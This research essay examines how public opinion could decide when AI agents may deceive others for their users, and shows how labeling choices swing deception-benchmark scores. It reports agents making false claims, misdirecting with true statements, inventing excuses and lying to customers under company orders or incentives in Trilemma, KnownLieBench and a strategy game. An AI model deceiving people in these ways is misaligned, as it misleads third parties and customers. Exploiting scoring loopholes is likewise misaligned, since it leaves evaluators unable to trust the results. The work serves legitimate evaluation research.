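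This result is theoretical, and the moral AI in the model has to cooperate even with someone who exploits it. An honest bargaining agent, by contrast, can keep its limit secret, check what it is told and reject a bad price. The car buyer can also go to another dealer. When Ao and Wu let people in the model refuse to deal with each other, one possible outcome is that everyone uses moral AI, including selfish people, because those who have it turn away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then have no advantage, but they still have one in other outcomes, so the option to refuse doesn't guarantee that demand for moral AI will survive.

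### Does the target agree?

On a third view, the target's consent matters more than the car buyer's survey answer or her instruction to the agent, neither of which comes from the dealer. A lie wrongs the person it deceives, and only that person can give up the right not to be deceived. This explains why a poker bluff wrongs nobody at the table, while a customer who is owed a refund has a complaint if a company's agent lies to her, even if the company authorized the lie.

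Carr's comparison of business to poker holds only if people in business have agreed to the bluffing, and Sherwood argues that they haven't. If both sides had agreed that certain statements might be false, saying so during the negotiation should do no harm. But if the car buyer's agent wrote that another dealer had offered $1,500 less and added that this might not be true, the dealer would ignore the claim. The lie works only if the dealer believes it is at least likely to be true, and he has little reason to believe that if he has agreed to be lied to.

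Poker bluffs work even though everyone knows that players bluff, because a bluff is a bet. The player loses money if an opponent calls it, so opponents take it seriously. Inventing a rival offer carries no such risk for the buyer, so poker isn't a good counterexample. A poker bluff is more like threatening to walk out, because the buyer may lose the car if the dealer lets her go.

Expecting a lie isn't the same as agreeing to it. Sherwood borrows Gil Hersch's point that people who commute through a dangerous neighbourhood haven't consented to being mugged. Car dealers may likewise know that buyers invent offers and still object. Sherwood allows that tourists haggling in a bazaar may consent, because everyone there expects lies and nobody needs the goods. He doesn't extend this to essential purchases, such as basic transport for a family, or to people who negotiate because their job requires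 it, a group that includes car salesmen.

Even genuine consent from both negotiators may not be enough, because their deal can affect others. In another of Sherwood's examples, a salesman lies about the demand for a machine that packages medicines. If the buyer pays too much as a result, the cost may fall on patients and taxpayers, who never consented.

Requiring consent would prohibit some lies that most people accept. The woman with Alzheimer's disease in the robot story may be unable to consent to the lie about her husband. The man in *Trilemma* whose colleagues are avoiding him because he harassed them would presumably refuse. The standard example in philosophy is a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. Sherwood notes that almost everyone thinks it is right to lie to him, and they would not require his consent.

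A defender of this view can reply that consent is one way to justify a deception and preventing serious harm is another. An agent also doesn't have to ask each person for permission to lie, since asking would usually defeat the purpose. Researchers can ask people in advance which kinds of deception they would accept if they were the ones deceived, as Levine did for lies between humans. The answers are also stated norms, but they come from people who have considered the lie from the deceived person's perspective, as Bok recommends.

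Such judgements are a better candidate for the public's standard than a general answer about honesty, which overlooks exceptions, or an instruction to an agent, which leaves out the target. Testers can still use what people delegate to see which lies agents will face pressure to tell. A convention can justify a bluff if both sides accept it. A false claim that the car buyer can't go above $20,000 might therefore be justified, if dealers accept it as part of haggling. The invented rival offer probably wouldn't be, because even lawyers may not invent one for their clients, and the dealer hasn't agreed to be misled about such facts.

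## How would each choice change the scoring of AI deception?

Testing an AI agent against a public standard requires turning people's opinions or choices into labels for what the agent may and may not do. Small decisions about how to make those labels can give a perfect score to a model that often deceives, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed.

### Turning opinions into labels

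The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the scenarios and list the deceptive acts that an agent might commit in them.
2. Ask people to judge each act, or record whether they have an agent do it.
3. Set a threshold, such as a minimum average rating or a majority.
4. Mark each act as permitted or forbidden, depending on which side of the threshold it falls.

The tester then runs a model through the scenarios and counts the runs in which it did something forbidden. For each run, let d be 1 if the model deceived someone and 0 if it didn't. Let p be 1 if the labels permit that deception and 0 if they forbid it. Over n runs, the violation rate is

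V = (1/n) × the sum of d(1 − p).

The model's behaviour determines d, and the tester's four steps determine p. A model that never deceives has a violation rate of zero whatever the labels, but every other model's score depends on both d and p.

The worked example below uses published results on bargaining tactics and die rolls. The researchers didn't collect these data to label a test, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

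### Bargaining tactics with a threshold of 4

Mell and colleagues had people rate bargaining tactics from 1 to 7, so a tester might permit deception if its average rating is above the midpoint of 4. In the largest study, the ten deceptive tactics averaged 3.86 among people who imagined bargaining in person and 4.17 among those who imagined having an agent do it. This threshold would allow the car buyer's agent to deceive the dealer but would not allow the buyer to do it herself.

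The two averages probably didn't fall on opposite sides of 4 by chance alone. With about 370 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3.74 to 3.98 for people without an agent and 4.04 to 4.30 for people with one. But the labels make a small difference look like a complete reversal. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 45% of people without an agent scored above 4, compared with about 55% of those with one. In the smaller repeat study, the average for people with an agent was exactly 4.00, so the label would depend on whether the tester had written "above 4" or "at least 4".

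The labels can also change within ten minutes. In the third study, the average score for deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after people bargained with a fair opponent, just enough to change its label from permitted to banned. Among people who bargained with a tough opponent, the average for misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09, so a tester who surveyed them afterwards would label it permitted instead of banned.

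Mell and colleagues write that "human endorsement of deception can be predictably manipulated". This should worry anyone who bases a test on such ratings, because a company that wanted lenient labels could have its respondents bargain with a tough opponent first. According to Young, the researchers suggest programming agents to become more deceptive after a tough negotiation, and warn that users may otherwise be dissatisfied. That might make an agent more faithful to its user's wishes, but if a test used the same standard, the same lie would pass or fail depending on how the user's last negotiation went.

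The combined score also hides how differently people rate the tactics in it. Across everyone in the largest study, withholding averaged 5.09, misrepresentation 3.69 and negative emotion, such as feigned anger, 3.40. The groups have three, three and four items, so together they average

(3 × 5.09 + 3 × 3.69 + 4 × 3.40) / 10 ≈ 3.99.

The combined result for agents is almost exactly at the threshold, although none of the three groups is close to it. A tester who labels each group separately would permit withholding and forbid the other two. The car buyer's agent could then hide her upper limit but not invent a rival offer, whereas the combined label would allow both.

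Separate labels also depend less on the exact threshold. Any threshold from 3.8 to 5.0 gives the same three labels in all three studies, if the tester uses the third study's ratings from before the negotiation. The largest study's averages for each type combine people with and without an agent, so the average for misrepresentation could have been above 4 among people with an agent. That seems unlikely, because everyone in the third study had an agent and misrepresentation averaged only 3.77 before the negotiation.

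### One false report, three labels

A tester who prefers delegated choices to ratings could use majority rule, which permits anything that more than half of people have a machine do. The table applies this rule to the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

| How people instructed the machine | Share who had it cheat | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 25% | Forbidden |
| Example data | 50% | Undecided |
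| Goal dial | 85% | Permitted |

The model may make the same false report in all three cases, such as reporting a 6 when the die showed a 3. But it would fail if its user had typed a rule and pass if she had turned a dial.

Even the label for the dial is uncertain. The 85% figure counts every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but fewer than half of people chose "maximize profit". A majority therefore supports some false reporting but not the maximum, so the tester would have to decide how much is too much. The figure also leaves out people who chose not to use the machine. Including them lowers the share to an estimated 45%, which would change the label back to "forbidden". Some of them may have declined because they objected to the cheating, which is a good reason to count them.

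### One model, four scores

We can see how the labels affect a model's score by applying them to the behaviour recorded in *Trilemma*, a simulated workplace in which agents try to keep two employees away from a colleague who harassed them. Taraz and colleagues ran ten simulations with each model, and two agents in each simulation had this aim. Four of the 20 agents that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made false claims, such as overstating how well their employee suited a different task. Another 11 misdirected their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason, and 5 did neither. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 agents made false claims, 7 misdirected and 11 did neither.

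Misdirection is hard to place in one group of bargaining tactics. An agent that says its employee wants to learn something new, when she wants to avoid a colleague, withholds the true reason and also implies a false one. The table therefore shows the separate labels both ways.

| Labels from the bargaining ratings | What they forbid | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, bargaining in person | False claims and misdirection | 75% | 45% |
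| Combined score, bargaining through an agent | Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Separate scores, misdirection treated as misrepresentation | False claims and misdirection | 75% | 45% |
| Separate scores, misdirection treated as withholding | False claims | 20% | 10% |

The violation rate for Claude Opus 5 ranges from 0% to 75% depending on the scoring choice, even though the messages being scored are the same. These scores are illustrative, since the people who rated the tactics were imagining a purchase such as a car and might be more forgiving of a lie that protects a harassed employee. The misdirection counts for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be too high, because Taraz and colleagues couldn't read these models' reasoning. For models whose reasoning they could read, they counted misdirection only if the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was giving a substitute reason.

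A tester can set p to the share of people who would permit the deception, instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, so that a small difference of opinion no longer causes a large jump in the score. With the estimated shares of 45% and 55%, Claude Opus 5 would score 41% under the in-person labels and 34% under the agent labels, instead of 75% and 0%. But developers would no longer get a yes or no on whether an agent may tell a particular lie.

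The choice of scenario can matter as much as the labels. In another version of the simulation, a colleague asks the employee for help at 4 p.m., the only time the man she is avoiding can meet. Her agent can accept the request and then tell him she is busy. When the employee had no reason to avoid him, agents nearly always moved or declined the colleague's request, so they could have done the same here. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as a fixed reason not to meet in 8 of 10 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 10, which reverses their order from the earlier version. The agents in this version also had a stricter instruction to keep secrets, which may explain part of the change.

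In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 5 also withdrew the excuse, sometimes in the same message. Taraz and colleagues still count these runs, because under their rules a later message never cancels an earlier one. A tester who thinks a prompt correction should clear the agent would give Claude Opus 5 a score of 0 out of 10. Choosing between these rules is another decision about what counts as acceptable, though it looks like a technical detail.

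### *Trilemma*: an employee who never gave permission

*Trilemma* and two other tests from 2026 treat permission differently, but none takes its labels from a survey of the public. Three tests are too few to show what the whole field does.

Taraz and colleagues set the standard for *Trilemma* themselves. They took their definition of deception from earlier work, including work by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. They treat any deception the employee didn't ask for as unsanctioned.

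An agent in the simulation has four main options when its colleagues demand a reason. It can deceive them, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and let its employee work with the man she wants to avoid. Refusing is honest and keeps the secret, but it tends to leave the work unassigned. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only 16 of 70 simulations ended with the tasks properly staffed.

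Because the options compete, scoring only deception rewards some behaviour that people might like even less. The researchers gave agents no confidentiality instruction, a moderate one or a strong one, and the table shows the results for 140 agents at each level.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed whom the employee was avoiding | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 20% |
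| Strong | 1% | 21% |

Agents without an instruction deceived less often, but most of them exposed something their employee had told a friend in confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise deceived less often than Claude Opus 5 but gave away the secret more often. A survey that asked only whether an agent may mislead a colleague would favour the agent that reveals the secret, and respondents might not realize that the alternative to misleading was revealing the secret. Taraz and colleagues acknowledge that the norm they used for private information may vary between cultures and individuals.

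The researchers also told agents running on five open-weight models never to lie on their employee's behalf. Of 100 agents, 28 still made false claims, compared with 30 of 100 without the instruction. The instruction makes the case against these claims much stronger, because they break an explicit rule and a tester no longer has to guess whether the employee would have welcomed them.

It is still unclear whether "never lie" forbids misdirection, which uses a true statement to mislead. Another 38 agents misdirected their colleagues under this instruction, compared with 34 without it. The researchers examined the reasoning of 14 open-weight agents that had used the 4 p.m. excuse, and 13 had treated inventing a reason as dishonest but selectively giving a true one as acceptable. If the public disagrees, a tester will have to forbid misleading truths explicitly.

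### KnownLieBench: an order from the company

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* presents KnownLieBench, a test with 112 cases from eight areas of customer service, including refunds, security deposits, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to what she asks for. In the other 48, the company has the right to refuse. These 48 cases show whether the test can distinguish a lie from a justified refusal.

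Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the company owes. If it answers incorrectly, the researchers don't score that case for deception, which makes them much less likely to mistake ignorance for lying. In the "emergent" condition, the model has a private business reason to deny the customer's claim, but no instruction to lie. In the "instructed" condition, the company orders it to lie.

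The researchers took the entitlements from laws and retailers' published policies, and human annotators checked each case against its source. They didn't survey the public, though consumer law in a democracy has some public authority. Those rules establish what the company owes the customer, but the researchers had to decide what counts as lying about it. They don't count an agent as lying if it only steers the customer towards the company's preferred option or fails to mention a refund she could have. The separate bargaining labels similarly permit withholding information but not misrepresenting it. Withholding is harder to justify in the refund cases, because a customer who never hears about her refund may lose it, while a dealer who doesn't know the buyer's limit can still refuse her price.

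We can use the published results to score the same model under two rules about authority. Under the first, a company's order makes a lie permissible, so only the lies in the emergent condition count. Under the second, the company can't waive the customer's right to the truth, so the lies it ordered count too. The table shows how often four of the 18 models lied to customers who were distrustful from the start.

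| Model | Incentive only | Ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

If lies told under orders are excused, Gemini 2.5 Flash looks far more honest than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those lies count, the two are about equally dishonest when ordered to lie, with a difference of 1.6 points, or one case in 64. GPT-5.5 passes either way. The second column doesn't show the effect of permission alone, because the prompt that orders the lie also gives the agent a deceptive role and several examples to imitate.

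The first column may also include some permission to lie. In the published example of the incentive prompt, the company tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". Like the dial marked "maximize profit", this instruction never mentions lying, but a manager who gave it to an employee could hardly claim to be surprised if the employee lied. The results are still good evidence of how models respond to pressure, but it is less clear that the company hasn't authorized the lies.

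A tester would also have to decide how to score a conversation in which the agent lies but tells the customer about her entitlement at some other point. This happened with about a third of the emergent lies told by the 15 models with full records. Leaving these conversations out would lower the average rate of lying from 21.9% to 14.7%. Someone who cares mainly about whether the customer learns what she can have might accept that exclusion, but the lie could still waste her time or persuade her to settle for less.

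### The sustainability game: permission in the rules

In the strategy game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the experimenters grant permission by adding text to the prompt. Twenty agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, manage industry and armies while drawing on a shared environment, and everyone loses if they exhaust it. They can attack their neighbours, and in some games they first announce whom, if anyone, they intend to attack. An announcement that doesn't match the agent's next move counts as a lie.

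Agents lied in 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. If a tester counts a lie as a violation only when the rules don't allow it, the violation rate is 44% in the games without permission and 0% in the games with it, so the agents get a perfect score where they lied more. This may be reasonable, because bluffing is an accepted part of games like poker. The permission also applies to every agent in these games, so those who might be deceived can deceive others too, unlike the customers in KnownLieBench.

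Some people might permit certain lies in such a game but not others. The researchers distinguish bluffs (threatening an attack that never comes), diversions (naming one target and attacking another) and backstabs (promising peace and then attacking). With permission, diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements, while backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. The remaining lies must be bluffs, at roughly 26% of announcements without permission and 30% with it. If only bluffs were labelled as permitted, the violation rates would be about 18% without permission and 35% with it. That rule would be reasonable because a neighbour who prepares for an attack that never comes usually loses less than one who is attacked without warning.

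How to score the 44% also depends on what a tester assumes when nobody has mentioned lying. The prompts in those games didn't give permission to lie, but the researchers don't describe them as prohibiting it either. A tester who thinks war games allow bluffing unless the rules forbid it would excuse many of these lies, while one who expects honesty unless the rules say otherwise would count them all.

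People who use agents for everyday tasks will often also not say whether the agent may lie. If the car buyer tells her agent only to get a good price, and it invents a rival offer, she has neither ordered the lie nor ruled it out. One reason not to treat her silence as permission is that most people who wrote instructions for the die-roll task asked for honest reports, even though a lie would have paid them more.

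## How can public views on permitted deception be collected more reliably?

Two large AI companies have asked members of the public to help write rules for their models. Neither designed its exercise to find out when people think an agent may deceive an outsider for its user, so the results don't settle what the car buyer's agent may tell the dealer. But their methods suggest how a better study would have to differ.

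### Two attempts to write rules with the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organizers wanted a sample roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

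Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles for how they should behave. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company turned the public's rules into a second constitution and trained a new model on it. The public's preferences matched the company's own constitution in some areas and differed in others. The work had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this work, about respect for disability rights.

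*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) starts from the view that developers shouldn't be the only ones who decide how models behave. But voting on rules for "our AI Chatbot" is a poor way to learn what people think about delegated deception. Someone who votes for a truthful chatbot probably imagines it talking to her, not to a car dealer on her behalf. She also votes on a general rule, which may leave out exceptions she would accept if someone described them.

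OpenAI avoided the second problem by asking about particular conversations. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their rankings. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the researchers had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this agreement may come from the model's earlier training, which used data about human preferences.

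OpenAI reports high agreement with its principles on "honesty and humility", but its two examples are about expressing uncertainty and not overstepping. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the 12 principles behind the survey's requests, and the rule against lying isn't one of them. So the survey shows that people like a chatbot to admit when it is unsure, but it provides little evidence about whether they would let it deceive someone else.

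The survey led to changes in the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit public input with several improvements in the September 2025 version, but don't list them. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, says one change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

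That rejection matters for deception too, because participants had compared responses to one request at a time and, as OpenAI notes, didn't necessarily consider wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. People might forgive one buyer's bluff but object to software that bluffs in every negotiation in the country. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final changes.

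Both kinds of exercise could cover deception if their organizers added the right questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in. The Collective Intelligence Project plans to use its Global Dialogues findings to test whether agents' actions reflect people's preferences.

### What the companies' rules allow

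OpenAI and Anthropic already have rules that cover the car buyer's agent, but the two companies' rules lead to different results. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model by default must not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out important information. Users and developers can override this rule only with explicit instructions. OpenAI's summaries of its two later updates, the most recent from August 2026, include no change to this rule.

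The honesty rule forbids the agent from inventing a rival offer if the buyer tells it only to get a good price, but not if she explicitly tells it to claim that another dealer has offered the car for $1,500 less. The agent may still refuse, because OpenAI has other rules against harmful conduct and warns that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

Requiring an explicit instruction to lie could prevent a good deal of deception. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most people turned a dial towards profit, but only about a quarter wrote rules that spelled out false reports. A setting called "maximize profit" isn't an explicit order to lie, so a model that followed OpenAI's rule would have to report the die rolls truthfully.

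The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter about false statements. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including with technically true statements meant to mislead. In the constitution's negotiation example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude may therefore keep the buyer's upper limit secret, but it should refuse to invent the offer even if she asks.

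Both companies are stricter than the public about kind lies. Claude's constitution rules out white lies and OpenAI prohibits them by default, whereas participants in the study by Rosero and colleagues approved, on average, of the care robot's lie. A company may have good reasons to be stricter, since its rule covers every conversation. But if it consults the public about honesty, it should ask about such cases directly and explain why its rule differs from the public's answers.

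### Paying people to identify a shared norm

People asked whether a lie is acceptable have an incentive to give the answer that makes them look good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a way to reduce this incentive in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then pick one action at random and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one in the group.

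A participant earns money by predicting how others will judge an action, so she has no financial reason to make herself look virtuous. Krupka and Weber tried this with two versions of a game in which one person decides how to divide $10. In one version, the decider started with all the money and could give some away. In the other, each player started with $5 and the decider could take from the other player. The possible outcomes were the same, but participants judged a decider who ended up with all $10 more harshly when she had taken the other player's $5. When people actually played the game, more of them split the money equally in the taking version, as Krupka and Weber had predicted from the ratings.

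The same task could show whether people think the norm against lying is weaker when an agent tells the lie. One group would rate a buyer who personally invents an offer, and another would rate a buyer who has an agent do it. If the ratings hardly differed but people still had agents lie more often than they lied themselves, a difference in norms probably wouldn't explain the extra lying.

The matching task can mislead because people can be wrong about what others think. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 privately consider the invented offer acceptable, but 90 expect most of the others to condemn it. The task will record about 90 ratings of "inappropriate", even though most of the group approves. Mason and colleagues found the opposite error among negotiators, who overestimated how much other people approved of deception. In a group like that, the task would overstate public tolerance of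 lying. Researchers should therefore also ask participants for their own view and compare the two answers.

People also need to know whose ratings they have to match. A buyer trying to match other buyers may answer differently from a buyer trying to match car dealers, and a group drawn from the general public will contain far more buyers than dealers.

### Making answers impossible to trace

Researchers can also make it impossible for anyone to know how a particular person answered. In a list experiment, half the participants see four harmless items and report how many they agree with, without saying which. The rest see the same list plus the sensitive item. For the car buyer's case, the question could be how many of these things an agent should be allowed to do:

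- write to a dealer at night
- ask for the car's service history
- open with a very low offer
- keep the buyer's phone number private
- invent a rival offer (half the participants only)

If people with the short list agree with 2.9 items on average and people with the longer one agree with 3.2, the estimated share who approve of the invented offer is

3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3,

or 30%. A lower figure when researchers ask another group directly would suggest that some people hide their approval.

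This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in both groups have a standard deviation of about 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to the same number of people. The list experiment would need roughly 16 times as many participants to be as precise, and at this size it can detect only a large amount of self-presentation.

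List experiments also can't show whether a particular woman approves of the lie, so researchers can't tell whether she ordered something she condemns, which is the information that matters most for the gap. They are better as a check on a separate sample, while the main study asks its participants directly.

### Changing roles and discussing the rule

If people answer differently because they imagine different situations, researchers can randomly assign each participant to answer as the principal, the target or a bystander. Sarkadi and colleagues did this in their survey, but with no money at stake. Roles are more likely to affect answers if buyers keep the money they save and sellers lose it.

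Assigning people roles shows how much their views depend on their interests, but not whose view should count. Researchers could instead have people choose a rule before they learn their role. If a participant has an equal chance of being the buyer or the seller, she can't favour one side without risking her own money. This applies Harsanyi's idea of judging as if one might be anyone affected. The choice isn't purely moral, since a selfish person could still choose the rule that earns her the most on average. Also, few people outside the laboratory are as likely to sell cars as to buy them.

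Respondents may also not have thought about the subject before. One remedy is to have them deliberate with balanced information, as in the forum on AI agents that Meta and its partners organized. A session on the invented offer would need to present the buyer's case for bluffing and the dealer's case against it. It should also explain the drawbacks of a ban, since people may not realize that a strictly honest agent could get them a worse price.

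Whoever writes the briefing material has a lot of influence over the result. An opening story about a pensioner cheated by a dealer will produce more sympathy for bluffing than one about a salesman who lives on commission. Speaking in front of others can also make people more eager to seem honest, which is the problem the list experiment tries to solve. After a weekend on the subject, participants no longer represent the general public, so their conclusions are better evidence of what people would think after reflection than of what they think now. Organizers can reduce these problems by having both sides approve the briefing and collecting private answers before and after the discussion.

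### A study of one lie

None of these methods measures what people tell an agent to do. A study is still needed in which the same people judge a single lie and decide whether to have an agent tell it.

Participants would bargain for real money over an item that costs the seller $2 and is worth $12 to the buyer, leaving $10 to divide. Sellers would know that some buyers have an offer from someone else, but they couldn't check which ones. The researchers would know, so they could tell when a buyer with no other offer lied by claiming to have one at $6. This lie closely matches the car buyer's and could be worth several dollars, compared with at most 25 cents in the die-roll task.

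The study has two sessions a week apart:

1. In one session, every participant is a buyer without a rival offer. The researchers assign her at random to bargain for herself, through another person or through a machine. Those with a delegate also get one of three interfaces: a list of messages to approve or reject, a box for written instructions, or a dial between accuracy and the best price.
2. In the other session, she learns that she will be a buyer, a seller or an uninvolved observer in a new round. Before it starts, she says whether it is acceptable for a buyer to claim a false offer in the way that her first condition involved, such as through a machine.

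Half the participants do the two sessions in reverse order. Researchers can then compare the two groups' answers from their opening sessions, which the other task can't have influenced. If the gap between these answers is about the same as the gap between the same people's answers a week apart, the order of the tasks probably didn't matter much.

The machine should send only messages that the buyer's instructions call for, because the study is about the buyer's choice and a current language model might lie without being told to or refuse when told to. When buyers write instructions, independent raters would judge whether they had asked for the lie, and the buyers would say what they had intended, as in the work by Köbis and colleagues. Buyers who use a dial would say what they expected their setting to do, which would help separate those who wanted a lie from those who chose a setting that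 looked like a sensible compromise.

The following numbers are invented, but they show what the results would look like for 200 people with a machine.

| | Ordered the lie | Did not order it |
|---|---|---|
| Called it acceptable | 40 | 20 |
| Called it unacceptable | 50 | 90 |

Here N, the share who approve of the lie, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. M, the share who have the machine lie, is 90 out of 200, or 45%, so the gap M − N is 15 percentage points. But 50 people, or 25%, ordered a lie they had condemned. The gap is smaller than 25 points because another 20 people, or 10%, approved of the lie but didn't order it.

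The same table for people who bargained in person would show how much of the gap is ordinary hypocrisy. If 25% of them also told a lie they had condemned, that would suggest that delegating to a machine had not widened the gap. The groups with human delegates would show whether any go-between has the same effect. Because these groups have the same three interfaces, they would also separate the effect of the machine from that of the dial.

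### How many people the study needs

The sample has to be large enough to detect an effect of the size that Mell and colleagues found, about a quarter of a standard deviation. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the distance from zero that counts as significant, and the other 0.84 makes the result pass that point 80% of the time. So

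0.25 = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 251.

The study therefore needs about 250 people in each group, which is enough to distinguish 15% from 25% on a yes-or-no choice. Distinguishing 24% from 26% would take more than 7,000 people in each group. If people tell human delegates to lie almost as often as they tell machines to, as they did with the written instructions in the die-roll task, this study couldn't rule out a difference of a few points.

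The design needs about 1,750 people across seven groups. One group bargains in person, and the other six each use a human or machine delegate with one of three interfaces. Randomly assigning roles within these groups doesn't require more people, since each role would still have more than 580. Some participants will fail attention checks or not return for the second session. If a quarter do, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,330 people.

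Testing whether the dial has a larger effect with machines than with humans requires more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation between those differences would require about 500 people in each of the four groups. Researchers with a limited budget might drop the written instructions and keep the dial and the message list, which differ most in how openly someone must ask for a lie.

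Measuring the gap between norms and choices takes fewer participants, because each person provides both answers. With the proportions in the invented table, about 120 people with a machine would give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap.

### Reporting disagreement

Whatever method researchers use to collect views, they can lose much information by reporting only an average. On a seven-point scale, an average of 4 could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the public finds a lie completely acceptable and the other half finds it completely unacceptable. A developer would have good reason to treat these cases differently.

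Hitzig and colleagues published a dataset that shows one way to preserve disagreement. Participants in OpenAI's survey also rated criteria for what a good response should do or avoid, from −10 to +10, and could add their own. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that contradict each other, for an average of 15.4 per request. A shorter version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

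Both versions predicted the crowd's combined ranking better than they predicted individual judgements. In a follow-up study, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response only a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's order for about 75% of pairs. A standard can therefore fit the average opinion quite well and still fail to match many individuals' views.

Reporting the roles separately is especially important for deception. The next table uses invented approval rates for three tactics. It labels a tactic "permitted" if a majority approves in every role, "forbidden" if a majority approves in none, and "contested" otherwise.

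| Tactic | Buyers | Sellers | Observers | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the buyer's limit | 85% | 75% | 80% | 80% | Permitted |
| Stating a false limit | 70% | 45% | 55% | 57% | Contested |
| Inventing a rival offer | 40% | 10% | 20% | 23% | Forbidden |

A tester who looked only at the average would permit the false limit, although most of the people who would hear it object. With about 580 people per role, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to 4 points, so a result of 48% or 52% should count as contested too.

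Polis offers another way to keep a majority from outweighing everyone else. It groups participants by how they vote and can score a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. A tactic accepted by 70% of one group and 20% of another scores 0.14, while one accepted by 45% of both scores about 0.20, even though both average 45%. The score favors agreement across groups, but it is hard to interpret without the original percentages, so researchers should publish those too.

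When people disagree about which deception is permitted, a tester can report two violation rates for a model, one that counts only forbidden deception and one that also counts contested deception. If a survey found that people firmly reject false claims but disagree about misleading truths, Claude Opus 5's violation rate in *Trilemma* would be 20% counting only false claims and 75% counting misleading truths as well. The gap between the two rates is the part of the score that depends on a question the public hasn't settled.
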